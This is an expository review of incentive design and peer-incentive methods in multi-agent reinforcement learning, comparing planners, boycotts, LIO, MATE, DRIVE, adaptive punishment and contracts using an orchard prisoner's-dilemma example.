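In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider agents that affect a shared system over time, such as countries that emit pollution. Each season, the planner announces taxes and subsidies, observes the results with some error and updates its estimates of what the agents want. It also varies the payments slightly at random, because otherwise it might stop learning. On average, the agents' behaviour approaches the social optimum and the taxes come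 to match the subsidies. If the planner has the power to tax, this largely answers the objection that it needs a large budget.

Their guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe the shared system. With the best choice of random variation, and ignoring a factor that grows very slowly, halving the bound on the average excess cost takes 8 times as many seasons when one number describes the system and about two million times as many when ten are needed. Actual performance may be better than the bound. The proof also assumes that agents play the exact equilibrium every season, so it does not cover agents that are still learning how to respond.

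Other work from 2026 simplifies the problem by leaving out the interaction between agents. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* does so explicitly, with the interaction planned for later work. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, analyses a planner with one learning agent. The planner first estimates the smallest payment that would make the agent take each action in each situation. This payment equals the most the agent could gain by choosing another action, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula. The planner then uses these estimates to steer the agent towards the highest combined welfare.

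In Helou's simulation, an agent could reach its goal quickly by polluting or take a costly detour that polluted less. A subsidy for the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution. The subsidy was a fixed amount set in advance to cover the agent's cost, so the simulation did not test the two-step method. Helou's measure of welfare also omits any cost of raising the money, because it treats payments as transfers that cancel out.

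### Good incentives can be hard to find

Even a planner that knows everything about the agents may settle on poor incentives. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the task as two linked problems, in which each agent finds its best policy given the payments and the planner looks for the best payments given those policies. In one of their examples, a payment of 1 to the first of two agents changes its behaviour and earns the planner 5, for a net gain of 4. Any smaller payment is a loss because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A planner that starts at zero and tries only small increases will therefore settle on paying nothing.

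The same difficulty appeared in their simulation of two robots on a grid. Each robot earned 10 at its preferred destination and 8 at a less desirable one, and the planner wanted both to go to the less desirable ones. The researchers ran their algorithm from three different sets of initial robot policies, always with initial payments of 2 per robot. The planner's final scores, after subtracting the payments, were 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94. Their proof guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where small changes do not help. The model also assumes that the robots do not affect one another and that a robot with two equally good options chooses the one the planner prefers. Pickers who compete for the same trees would violate the first assumption.

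### Someone has to choose the goal

The robots also show that a planner's goal can differ from the agents' goals. Baumann and colleagues' planner maximised the agents' total payoff, but the planners of Wei and colleagues, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and Yorulmaz and Başar all pursue their own objectives. Monderer and Tennenholtz state that the interested party may serve the community or itself. None of these methods requires the agents to approve of the goal.

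If the planner is a trained neural network, owners may also struggle to work out what it is rewarding. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes such a planner, which learned to allocate a shared resource among connected agents. To help people understand its policy, the researchers distilled it into simpler rules based on how much of the resource was available and how many connections an agent had.

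Even a planner that wants only the highest total payoff may have to choose between agents. In the provider example, the two agents get 10 between them whichever one has the fast provider. The planner could swap its promises so that agent 2 gets 6 and agent 1 gets 4, again at no cost.

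## The case for agents that reward and penalise one another

A boycott works only when most agents already comply. A planner needs money or authority, and somebody has to choose its goal. Agents could do without a boycott or a planner if they changed one another's rewards directly. Suppose picker B finds fewer apples whenever A overpicks. B could penalise A for overpicking or reward A for stopping, and A could learn from this as it does from anything else that affects its reward. Researchers call such rewards and penalties peer incentives.

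The agent that suffers from a violation is often the first to notice it, and it can respond at once. Nobody has to decide what is best for the group, because each agent defends its own interests. The chance to punish can also greatly increase cooperation. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a language model contributed 94–97% of its endowment to a shared pool when the game had a punishment stage, but only 31% at one point in its training when the game had no such stage.

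Peer incentives may work even when most agents are selfish. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained five agents in Harvest, a game where apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in an area picked bare. Each agent could fire a beam that reduced another agent's reward. One agent with a strong aversion to earning less than the others was enough to improve the group's harvest, even when the other four were ordinary selfish learners.

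### Four earlier methods in one dilemma

In the orchard version of the prisoner's dilemma, two pickers get 3 each if both show restraint and 1 each if both overpick. If only one overpicks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Hughes and colleagues' method, inequity aversion, gives agent $i$ the training reward

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

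where $r_i$ is its payoff and $N$ is the number of agents. The first deduction resembles envy, since it grows when others are ahead, and the second resembles guilt. In longer games the formula compares recent totals, because agents seldom collect apples at the same moment. The researchers got their best results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

With those weights, inequity aversion alone does not solve the orchard's dilemma. A lone overpicker is 4 ahead of its neighbour, so guilt reduces its reward from 4 to 3.8, still more than the 3 it would get by holding back. The guilt weight would have to exceed 0.25 to make holding back the better choice. Envy lowers the restrained neighbour's reward to −20, which makes restraint next to an overpicker even less attractive.

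Envy helped in Harvest because the agents could fine one another. In a group of five with $\alpha=5$, an envious agent's training reward rises by 1.25 for every point it takes off a richer agent's lead. It therefore learns to fine greedy agents, and they learn to be less greedy. Like the boycotting reward, the envious reward falls when another agent does well, but it has no detector, so an envious agent would fine anyone who was ahead, including one who was simply faster.

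Agents can also learn what rewards to give each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a small game in which one agent must pull a lever, and lose 1, before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. The agent at the door would gain by giving the other a reward of 2 for pulling the lever. An ordinary learner struggles to discover this because it looks for benefits within a single episode, while the reward it gives changes the other agent's behaviour only after many episodes.

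Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, takes the other agent's learning into account. Each agent has a second neural network that decides how much to reward every other agent for what it has just done. The agents play an episode, update their policies using the rewards they received, and play another. Each agent then adjusts its reward-giving network according to what it earned in the second episode, minus a deduction for the rewards it gave in the first. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the orchard, a reward of 1.5 for restraint would be enough, because overpicking gains only 1.

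The charge for giving a reward affects only how the giver's second network learns. The reward doesn't come out of the giver's payoff, so the method doesn't specify who would pay for it in a real orchard.

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), each agent chooses its own action at each step and also names an action to penalise. If its partner takes the named action, the partner loses reward equal to the penalty and the agent gains the same amount. This gain removes the temptation to leave punishment to others. A penalty of 2 worked best in the paper's two-player games. With larger penalties, groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents reached more than 90% cooperation in a public goods game.

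The same payment can also reward agents for penalising restraint. If B always holds back, A gains 2 a round by switching from penalising overpicking to penalising restraint, so a pair that penalises only overpicking is not in equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in their analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that cooperation lasted because the agents experimented less as training went on. In a typical run with 64 agents, about 50 cooperated and penalised defection, but about 14 ended up penalising cooperation.

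In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent sees a public record of who punished whom and in what circumstances. Rewards stay private, because an owner's reward function may be proprietary or built from users' data. Each agent trains a classifier on the record to predict what the group would punish. The agent gets a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a deduction twice as large for punishing anything else.

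This strengthens whatever pattern of punishment appears first. In one game, berries grew faster if most of them were the same colour, and every agent preferred either red or green. Groups using the method harvested more on average, but some settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If the classifiers kept learning throughout training, returns rose early and then fell. When Tang and colleagues tried the method in their coin game, both agents learned to punish everything and neither learned to collect coins.

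The table shows picker A's training reward under each method. The last row assumes that the group has come to punish overpicking with a loss of 1.5, and leaves out the bonus for punishing.

| | B holds back, A holds back | B holds back, A overpicks | B overpicks, A holds back | B overpicks, A overpicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No incentives** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Inequity aversion, without fines** | 3 | 3.8 | −20 | 1 |
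| **LIO, with 1.5 for restraint** | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Penalty of 2, paid to the other picker** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Public norm against overpicking** | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last three rows, A does better by holding back regardless of what B does. But each needs an incentive of the right size, which depends on the payoffs.

### Exchanging differences instead of fixed amounts

MATE, a method from *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), shows the problem of size most clearly. An agent that is doing at least as well as usual sends each neighbour a token of thanks, which counts as a reward. A neighbour that is also doing well, counting the token, sends one back, while one that is still doing badly returns a negative token. A lone overpicker that thanks its victim therefore receives a penalty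 in reply.

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) calculated how the tokens change a prisoner's dilemma. By their formula, the orchard needs a token worth at least 1, and a token of 1.5 makes restraint the better choice in every case. If the owners then start recording harvests in units ten times smaller, all the payoffs become ten times larger. The orchard itself hasn't changed, but the token is now too small and both pickers overpick again.

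Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has no fixed amount to set. After each step, it works as follows:

1. An agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected, counting both its reward and its estimate of future rewards. If so, it sends its reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training, and sends back the difference.
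3. The agent adds the lowest answer it received to its reward, and subtracts the lowest answer it gave.

If agent $i$'s reward is $u_i$ and agent $j$'s average is $\bar{u}_j$, then $j$ answers $i$'s request with $\Delta_{i,j}=\bar{u}_j-u_i$. Agent $i$'s training reward becomes

$$u'_i=u_i+\min_j\Delta_{i,j}-\min_j\Delta_{j,i}$$

where a minimum counts as zero if there were no answers.

Suppose A keeps overpicking while B holds back. A gets 4 and sends that number to B. B's average is 0, so B answers with $0-4=-4$, and A's training reward becomes $4-4=0$. B did worse than it expected and sends no request, but it subtracts the −4 it gave, so its training reward becomes $0+4=4$ and the two pickers have swapped rewards. When both do the same thing, their rewards match their averages, so the differences are zero and their training rewards equal their original rewards.

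Altmann and colleagues' main theorem is that this swap, which exchanges the lone defector's payoff with its victim's, makes cooperation the better choice in any two-player prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other agent does. In the orchard, A now gets 3 for holding back and 0 for overpicking if B holds back, and 4 for holding back and 1 for overpicking if B overpicks. The theorem covers only the incentives, so it does not guarantee that learners will find the new equilibrium.

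The full swap also penalises only sustained exploitation. In a two-player game, a lone defector's training reward equals its victim's average, because its own reward cancels: $u_i+(\bar{u}_j-u_i)=\bar{u}_j$. If B has averaged 3 so far and A overpicks for the first time, A gets about 3, the same as for holding back. A begins to lose only as B's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose this so that a single lucky or unlucky step would not trigger a large penalty.

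Using the lowest answer also keeps a defector's penalty from shrinking as the group grows, because the penalty depends on the neighbour the defector has harmed most.

### When the rewards change

Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the differences by ten, so DRIVE still swaps the same two payoffs. The table compares DRIVE with MATE, using a token of 1.5 throughout.

| A's training reward | B holds back, A holds back | B holds back, A overpicks | B overpicks, A holds back | B overpicks, A overpicks |
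|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATE** | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **MATE, payoffs ten times larger** | 33 | 38.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| **DRIVE** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **DRIVE, payoffs ten times larger** | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

More generally, if every reward $u$ becomes $cu+b$ with $c > 0$, the DRIVE reward changes in the same way. Altmann and colleagues train their agents on returns rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes $c$ and $b$, so the agents learn exactly as they would have without the change. Ordinary selfish learners are also unaffected if they rescale their returns, but Altmann and colleagues point out that this only makes them defect reliably.

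The guarantee requires the same change for every agent. If A's owner counted apples and B's owner counted kilograms, the differences they exchanged would mean little. Owners who build their agents separately have no particular reason to agree on units.

The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, the coin game with two or four agents that can take one another's coins, and a version of Harvest with twelve agents. The researchers ran each method 20 times. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well, and they did best in both versions of the coin game and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead.

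The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways. In one case the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. DRIVE kept agents cooperating almost as well as before, with brief dips only when the scale repeatedly approached zero. MATE withstood only the steady growth, and only in Harvest. In all other cases its performance deteriorated, sometimes below that of agents with no peer incentives. LIO held up in the four-player coin game but deteriorated in the other games.

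Inequity aversion never beat ordinary selfish learning in the coin game, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Altmann and colleagues used the weights from Hughes and colleagues. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma they tested, guilt would need a weight above 1/3 to deter a lone defector, and they gave it 0.05. Neither game let agents fine each other, which is how envy had worked in Harvest. The results for MATE are more convincing, because its token was the right size before the rewards changed. Later versions, including *MEDIATE* (2024) and *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), aim to do without a fixed token.

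### Agents that keep quiet or lie

DRIVE depends on the messages agents send one another, and Altmann and colleagues examine what happens when agents withhold or falsify them. DRIVE offers little protection when there are only two agents. If B does not answer A's request, A keeps its reward of 4. A also keeps it by sending no request, since B then has nothing to answer.

Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent defector gains no lasting advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but their own figures for two players do not support this. The silent defector keeps its full payoff, and the exchange it gives up is worth nothing, since all the differences are zero while both agents cooperate. In the orchard, A would get 4 for overpicking silently and 3 for holding back. If both pickers reasoned this way, they would be back in the original dilemma.

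Because only the lowest answer counts, one neighbour that falsely reports a very low average can impose a large penalty on an agent that has done nothing wrong. The researchers describe this as a weakness of the method.

Larger groups are more robust because if one neighbour withholds its answer, another that the defector has also harmed can still deliver the penalty. In the paper's appendix, Altmann and colleagues work out how many agents have to comply. Every agent needs at least one neighbour that answers truthfully, and they call a group of compliant agents that achieves this a dominating set. If everyone can message everyone else, two compliant agents are enough. If twelve pickers stand in a ring and can message only the pickers next to them, six are enough if they stand in pairs separated by two non-compliant pickers.

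(The usual definition of a dominating set is weaker. Four pickers, one in every three, would satisfy it in this ring, but they would have no compliant neighbour to answer their own requests.)

Two agents, or even half the group, are far fewer than the 80% that Sun and colleagues assume for a boycott. But unlike a boycott, punishment here also depends on the violator's help, because the defector has to send the request. An agent that always defects and never reports its reward escapes punishment no matter how many neighbours comply, and according to the appendix, no method based on self-reported signals can punish it.

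### Punishing what hurts, and stopping when it does not work

Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, detects defection without relying on a defector's report. Each agent first learns which actions harm it by training a neural network to predict, in a given situation, which action by another agent would reduce its reward the most. An action counts as defection if the network assigns it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely.

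The fine depends on how harmful the action is. In a game where agents could contribute all, some or none of their money to a shared pool, the method imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% of it for contributing 0.1, 70% for contributing 0.2 and none for contributing everything.

A fine also costs the punisher. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that both sides lose and nobody receives what they lose. Tang and colleagues therefore reduce punishment that does not work. They divide play into periods and count punishment as successful in a period if the other agent defected less often than before or hardly defected at all. The probability of punishing its next defection is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed, so if it failed in four periods out of ten, the probability is 0.6.

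The fine has to be large enough to change the best choice. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, $n$ agents each have an endowment $e$ to contribute or keep. The game multiplies the contributions by $r$ and divides the result equally. An agent that contributes gives up $e$ and gets back $er/n$. If it keeps its money, each of the other $n-1$ agents fines it $\delta$. The advantage of contributing is therefore

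$$\frac{er}{n}-e+(n-1)\delta$$

With five agents, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, contributing changes an agent's payoff by $0.6-1+4\delta$. Contributing is therefore better when the fine $\delta$ is above 0.1. The loss from punishing others is not included, because it is the same whether or not the agent contributes.

The calculation assumes that all four others punish every time. If only one did, the fine would have to exceed 0.4.

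Tang and colleagues tested fines in steps of 0.1. A fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation if the punisher lost 0.4 or less of its own reward by punishing, but failed at larger losses. A fine of 0.3 worked at every loss they tried, up to 1.4. The theory implies that the punisher's loss should make no difference, but at a fine of 0.2 it determined whether the agents cooperated. Tang and colleagues call their results highly consistent with the theory, which is true when the loss is small. They suggest that large losses make it harder to learn to cooperate.

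They also removed each part of the method in turn. The table shows the group's total reward, not counting fines. In the snowdrift game, any agent can clear a path for everyone but loses reward by doing so. In foraging, some agents can take forbidden berries that ruin the harvest for the rest.

| | Coin game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
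| **Untrained network for spotting defection** | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| **Punishing every defection** | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Recognising defection mattered in every game, not only the coin game. Reducing punishment that didn't work made almost no difference, because these agents soon stopped defecting. It mattered only against opponents programmed never to change. The full method gradually stopped punishing them, while the version without this feature kept giving up reward to punish them, with no effect.

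The method's fine still has to be matched to the size of the payoffs, which is the problem DRIVE was designed to avoid. Tang and colleagues chose each game's fine to outweigh the gain from defecting, using 0.7 in the public goods game. If the payoffs there were ten times larger, the fine would have to exceed 1.

### Penalties that an owner can ignore

Both theorems assume that a defector trains on the altered reward, as do many peer incentive methods. Yang and colleagues assume it is common knowledge that every agent learns from the rewards it receives, and Phan and colleagues note that earlier methods assumed agents would include incentives in their learning. This assumption is reasonable in a simulation, where one researcher writes the code for every agent. When the agents have different owners, whether it is reasonable depends on what the penalty is.

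DRIVE's penalty is a number in a message. It is used only to update a policy and doesn't transfer any apples. If agent A overpicks and agent B responds with −4, A's owner still has four apples and can secretly train A on those, ignoring the penalty.

The result could be worse than having no incentives. Suppose A sends its requests honestly but its owner discards the answers. B still follows the method, so its training reward for holding back while A overpicks is 4, even though B's owner receives nothing. B therefore learns to let A exploit it. Altmann and colleagues state that they assume every agent applies the reward rule, but they do not analyse this case, which benefits a defector more than sending no requests. If A sent no requests, B's training reward would be 0, and B would eventually learn to overpick too.

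A fine that takes something from the owner is harder to ignore. The beam in Harvest took reward from the agent it hit. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, a punished agent could not move for 25 steps and missed berries it could have eaten. An owner who leaves such losses out of the training reward still bears them, as with a planner's fines. Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation could work between different owners if its fines took something from them, and so could Schmid and colleagues' transfers.

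Agents need a way to impose such a fine, since a picker cannot simply take apples from another's basket. Each owner could pay a deposit before the season, and the other owners could claim from it, but somebody would have to hold the deposits and check the claims. That person would have some of a planner's powers, though the pickers would still decide when to punish.

Even a real fine works only if it continues, and under Tang and colleagues' method, agents that do not respond are punished less and less. Suppose an owner in the public goods game leaves fines out of the training reward, so that its agent never contributes. At first, four fines of 0.7 cost the owner 2.8 a round, far more than the 0.4 it gains by keeping its money. After 20 periods, the probability of punishment would have fallen to 5% and the average total in fines to 0.14 a round. The owner would then be 0.26 a round better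 off than if its agent contributed. The rule is meant to save punishers money, but it also benefits an owner who can afford the early fines.

The agents learn how to play the game, but they do not learn that rule. A fixed formula decides whether they punish and how severely. The experiments therefore show that agents learn to cooperate when others are certain to follow the formula, but not that an agent would find punishing worth the loss to itself. Tang and colleagues let several other kinds of learner choose when to punish, and most failed to learn to do so effectively. Agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) that discussed and wrote their own rules never proposed punishing one another at a loss to themselves in 30 trials, although they often suggested penalties for an overseer to administer. An agent's owner might reasonably prefer an overseer too, since an agent that punishes bears the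 loss alone while all the others benefit.

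## Will anyone accept a reward function that costs them?

Nobody can force an owner in a decentralised system to follow a rule, including a rule to punish rule-breakers. The boycott that Sun and colleagues propose depends on owners choosing to install a training reward that lowers their own harvest. Peer incentives have a similar weakness, because under DRIVE an owner can escape penalties by keeping its agent silent.

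### What a boycott costs the boycotters

In Sun and colleagues' quota experiment, each compliant picker collected 976.0 apples an episode when there was one violator and no boycott. At a boycotting ratio of 1, the lowest tested ratio at which the violator no longer gained from its violation, each compliant picker collected 949.5, or 26.5 fewer. If the violator then complies, each picker collects 984.7, which is 8.7 more than it got by tolerating the violation. By a rough calculation, the boycotters therefore need about three episodes of compliance to recover the apples lost in each boycotted episode. If the violator needed 1,000 episodes to change its behaviour, they would recover their losses roughly 3,000 episodes later.

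This inference rests on averages whose spread is unknown. The gain of 8.7 apples is less than 1% of a harvest and could be due to chance, in which case boycotters might never recover the apples they lose. In the greed experiment, the boycott became effective at a ratio of 1.5, where each boycotter lost 33.3 apples and stood to gain only 0.7 per episode, so recovering the loss would take about 48 episodes. In the ten-picker experiment, however, a compliant picker seemed to lose nothing from the boycott.

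Owners bear this loss only while a violation continues. But that may be a long time if the violator has to learn about the boycott from experience or doubts that it will last.

Even if boycotting gains an agent more apples than it loses, its owner could do better by keeping to the quota and leaving the boycotting term out of the reward function. The agent would probably avoid most of the 26.5-apple loss, and it would still gain the 8.7 apples if the others made the violator give in. Sun and colleagues compare breaking the rule with complying, but all their compliant agents boycott, so the comparison doesn't cover this option.

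The boycott might well succeed without any one owner's agent. At a ratio of 1, the four boycotters reduced the violator's harvest by 171.6 apples, while overpicking had gained it only 78.6. If each boycotter accounts for a quarter of the reduction, or 42.9 apples, then three would take 128.7 apples from the violator and two would take 85.8, both more than it gained. Two of the four owners could therefore drop out and overpicking would still leave the violator worse off, so every owner would prefer to be one of those two. The equal shares are an assumption, because no experiment varied the number of boycotters.

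Sun and colleagues recognise that a boycott may lose supporters if it leaves them worse off. They compare the boycotting ratio to a tax rate: raising it brings in more money but also tempts more people to evade. They expect the ratio and the share of compliant agents to reach a balance, and leave the question for future work. Unlike a government, which can pursue tax evaders, the orchard has nobody to pursue an owner that stops boycotting.

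### Leaving the punishment to others

Second-order free-riding means following a rule but leaving others to enforce it. One remedy is to punish those who do not punish violators. Sun and colleagues' proposal could include this, because they describe the boycott as "a new regulation", and an owner that refused to take part would be violating it.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) calculates how severe such a penalty must be. In its model, individuals on a grid each follow one of three strategies, and the more successful strategies spread. Punishers contribute to a public good and also pay $\beta$ into a punishment fund. Cooperators contribute only to the public good. Defectors contribute to neither. The fund fines each defector $\gamma$ and each cooperator a fraction $\delta$ of that amount.

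Punishers and cooperators give the same to the public good, so they differ only in that punishers pay $\beta$ and cooperators pay the fine $\delta\gamma$. Punishers do better when

$$\delta\gamma>\beta$$

If joining the punishment fund costs 1 and cooperators who don't join pay half the full fine, the full fine has to exceed 2. In Perc's simulations, punishers died out when the full fine was 1.99, and these cooperators died out when it was 2.01. Under favourable conditions, the fund could stay solvent even when half the population defected, but not if any of these cooperators survived. Perc concludes that such cooperators, known as second-order free-riders, threaten punishment more than defectors do.

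By the same comparison, an owner that refused to boycott would have to lose more than 26.5 apples an episode. Somebody would also have to notice the refusal. Payments into Perc's fund are due in advance, so non-payers are easy to spot. In an orchard without violators, however, boycotters and non-boycotters behave alike. Even when a violator appears, a picker that goes to a quiet tree may be shirking or may just be near it. Punishing shirkers also burdens whoever does it, so owners could again leave it to others.

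*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that free-riding can gradually undo punishment among learning agents. Each of ten agents can contribute 1 to add 3 to a public good, defect by taking a share without contributing, or stay out and receive a fixed 1. Punishers contribute too, and give up another 0.35 for each defector to make it lose 2. A punisher therefore ends up 0.35 worse off than an ordinary contributor for each defector, or 0.70 worse off if two of the other nine agents defect. Learners drift towards contributing without punishing, and once few punishers remain, defecting becomes profitable again. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, no starting mix of strategies led to lasting cooperation. When punishers also punished the ordinary contributors, some starting mixes did, which agrees with Perc's result.

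Dong and colleagues' own remedy is based on homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate, which they adapt into a tendency for contributors to make the same choice about punishing. Punishers and ordinary contributors are similar in that both contribute, so the researchers gave whichever type was in the minority a 20% chance of converting to the other. Where punishers are common, this tendency outweighs the extra reward from not punishing. It produced lasting cooperation from a wider range of starting mixes than the fines on contributors had. But where few contributors punish, the same tendency works against punishment.

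The researchers then tested homophily in longer games, including Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river and cleaning earns nothing. Each agent could reward or penalise the others by giving up a little of its own reward, and its learning rule encouraged it to do so in the same way as agents that behaved like it. In a group of five, three agents learned to eat apples and reward the two that cleaned. Removing the homophily term significantly lowered returns, especially in larger groups.

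Dong and colleagues argue that homophily avoids creating another level of free-riding. That is true in their experiments, where every agent has the homophily term. But if agents had different owners, an owner could leave the term out so that their agent wouldn't lose reward by rewarding and penalising others. Homophily therefore needs the same kind of consent as the boycott.

Agents may need less persuading to punish others if punishing benefits them. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), populations of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish their own partner, a member of another pair, or both, depending on the condition. In half the conditions, they could also choose partners by reputation, which improved when an agent cooperated or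 punished a defector. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

Punishing reduced an agent's reward by 10 and its target's by 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a bonus. With a bonus of 12, for a net gain of 2, every population settled on cooperation. With a bonus of 7, for a net loss of 3, none did, because the agents never learned to punish. A good reputation helped punishers attract partners, but this did not make up for a net loss of 3.

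When punishment was profitable, punishing members of other pairs produced more cooperation than punishing one's own partner, and allowing both produced the most. However, populations that could punish only their own partners had the highest total reward, because they ended up punishing least.

The defector loses only 3, so at least 9 of the 12 that the punisher gains must come from an outside party or from a bonus in the punisher's own training reward. The boycotting reward is such a bonus. It makes hurting a violator worthwhile for the agent, which therefore has no reason to free-ride. But the bonus contains no apples, so the agent's owner still bears the loss and is still tempted to free-ride. In the quota experiment, a boycott at a ratio of 1 reduced the five pickers' combined harvest by 277.6 apples an episode, and none of them collected more as a result.

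### The game between owners

An owner that chooses its agent's training reward is playing a game with the other owners, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the "meta-game". In one of their examples, two competing firms both misstate their costs and both end up worse off, but another example has a better outcome.

Agent A chooses between an action that requires little sacrifice and one that requires more, while agent B chooses whether to help A. The table shows what A's owner actually receives.

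| | B does not help | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the costly action** | 1 | 3 |
| **A takes the cheap action** | 2 | 4 |

A has two actions, and the first loses A's owner 1 whatever B does. B gains 1 by helping when A takes the first action and loses 1 by helping when A takes the second. If both owners are honest, A's agent learns the second action, B's agent learns not to help, and A's owner gets 2.

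Now suppose A's owner tells its agent that the costly action is worth 5, not 1, when B does not help. A's agent will then take the costly action whenever B helps too rarely. The agents' average play settles with A taking the costly action half the time and B helping three quarters of the time. A's owner really gets 2.5 on average from the costly action and 3.5 from the other, so it averages 3 overall. It has gained 1 by giving its agent a preference it does not share. If B's owner then misreports in its own interest, the two owners can get close to 3 and 4, which is more than either would get with honest agents.

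In some games, misreporting doesn't change what the owners end up with. In one example where the players' interests conflict, the owners get 1/5 and 1/3 if both are honest. Either could gain by misreporting alone, but when both choose their best reports, they get the same amounts as before.

A's owner gained by misreporting because B's agent responded to A's behaviour in particular. Among many boycotters, one owner's choice has much less effect on the violator, so the owner has less to gain from the sacrifice.

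A proposal that owners install a particular reward function is therefore only advice about how to play the meta-game. A selfish owner will follow the advice only if no other reward function would earn that owner more, given what the other owners have installed. An owner that promised to use a boycotting ratio of 1 could secretly set it to 0.1.

The violator's owner could also train its agent to overpick regardless of the boycott and wait for the others to give up. At a ratio of 1, the violator loses 93.0 apples an episode this way compared with complying. If the boycott then collapses, it gains 78.6 an episode. On these averages, the violator would need about 1.2 later episodes to recover its loss from each boycotted episode, compared with three for the boycotters.

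### Contracts that everyone has to sign

Owners may be more willing to change their rewards if they all benefit and nobody can profit by staying out. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a contract with these features. Before the game begins, one agent proposes how much the agents will pay each other depending on what happens in the game. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. After signing, agents can still act as they like, but the payments apply automatically.

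One of their contracts requires a defector to pay 1.5 to a cooperator. In the orchard's prisoner's dilemma, this contract would produce the following payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B overpicks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A overpicks** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, each picker does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Without it, both would overpick and get 1, so both have reason to sign and get 3. Neither ever has to make a payment, whereas boycotters lose apples in every episode until the violator gives in.

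The veto also stops an owner from staying out while the others sign, because there is no contract if it refuses. But an owner that profits from breaking the rule has the same veto. In Sun and colleagues' ten-picker experiment without a boycott, the two potential violators each collected 116.1 more apples when both overpicked than when both complied. They would refuse a contract that made them comply unless each received at least that much in return. The other eight pickers would each have to contribute about 29 apples to cover this, and the paper does not report whether compliance was worth that much to them.

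Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts always lead to the highest possible total reward if the agents can see the whole state of the game and one agent proposes a contract from a wide enough range. The result applies to equilibria in which no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out.

However, the proposer keeps the whole benefit. In the orchard, the two pickers can get 6 between them, and B would get 1 without a contract. A can therefore propose that B give A 2 for the right to sign, which leaves B with the same 1 and A with 5. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make the result fairer, but this may lower the total. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee no longer holds.

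The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, running each combination five times. In each game, they designed the contract and left one number for the agents to settle, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes.

In harder games, agents that learned about contracts and the game together sometimes settled on poor contracts. So the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, to teach them what each contract was worth, and only then let them propose and accept contracts. In Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game, this did at least as well as a central controller trained to choose everyone's actions, except in Harvest with two agents, where the agents hardly competed. However, only two randomly chosen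 agents' decisions to accept counted at a time during training, so with eight agents, agreement was easier to reach than if all seven others had held a veto.

The method assumes perfect enforcement. The simulation changes the agents' rewards directly, so nobody can sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Real owners would need a court, a deposit or a program that controlled the apples, as well as a reliable record of who did what. They could still agree the terms themselves, without a planner.

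### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract that doesn't list forbidden actions, in which agents agree once, before playing, to share a fixed proportion of their rewards. They object that extra terms in a training reward "may not be rational to adopt" for self-interested agents, and their method uses only rewards that the game itself gives.

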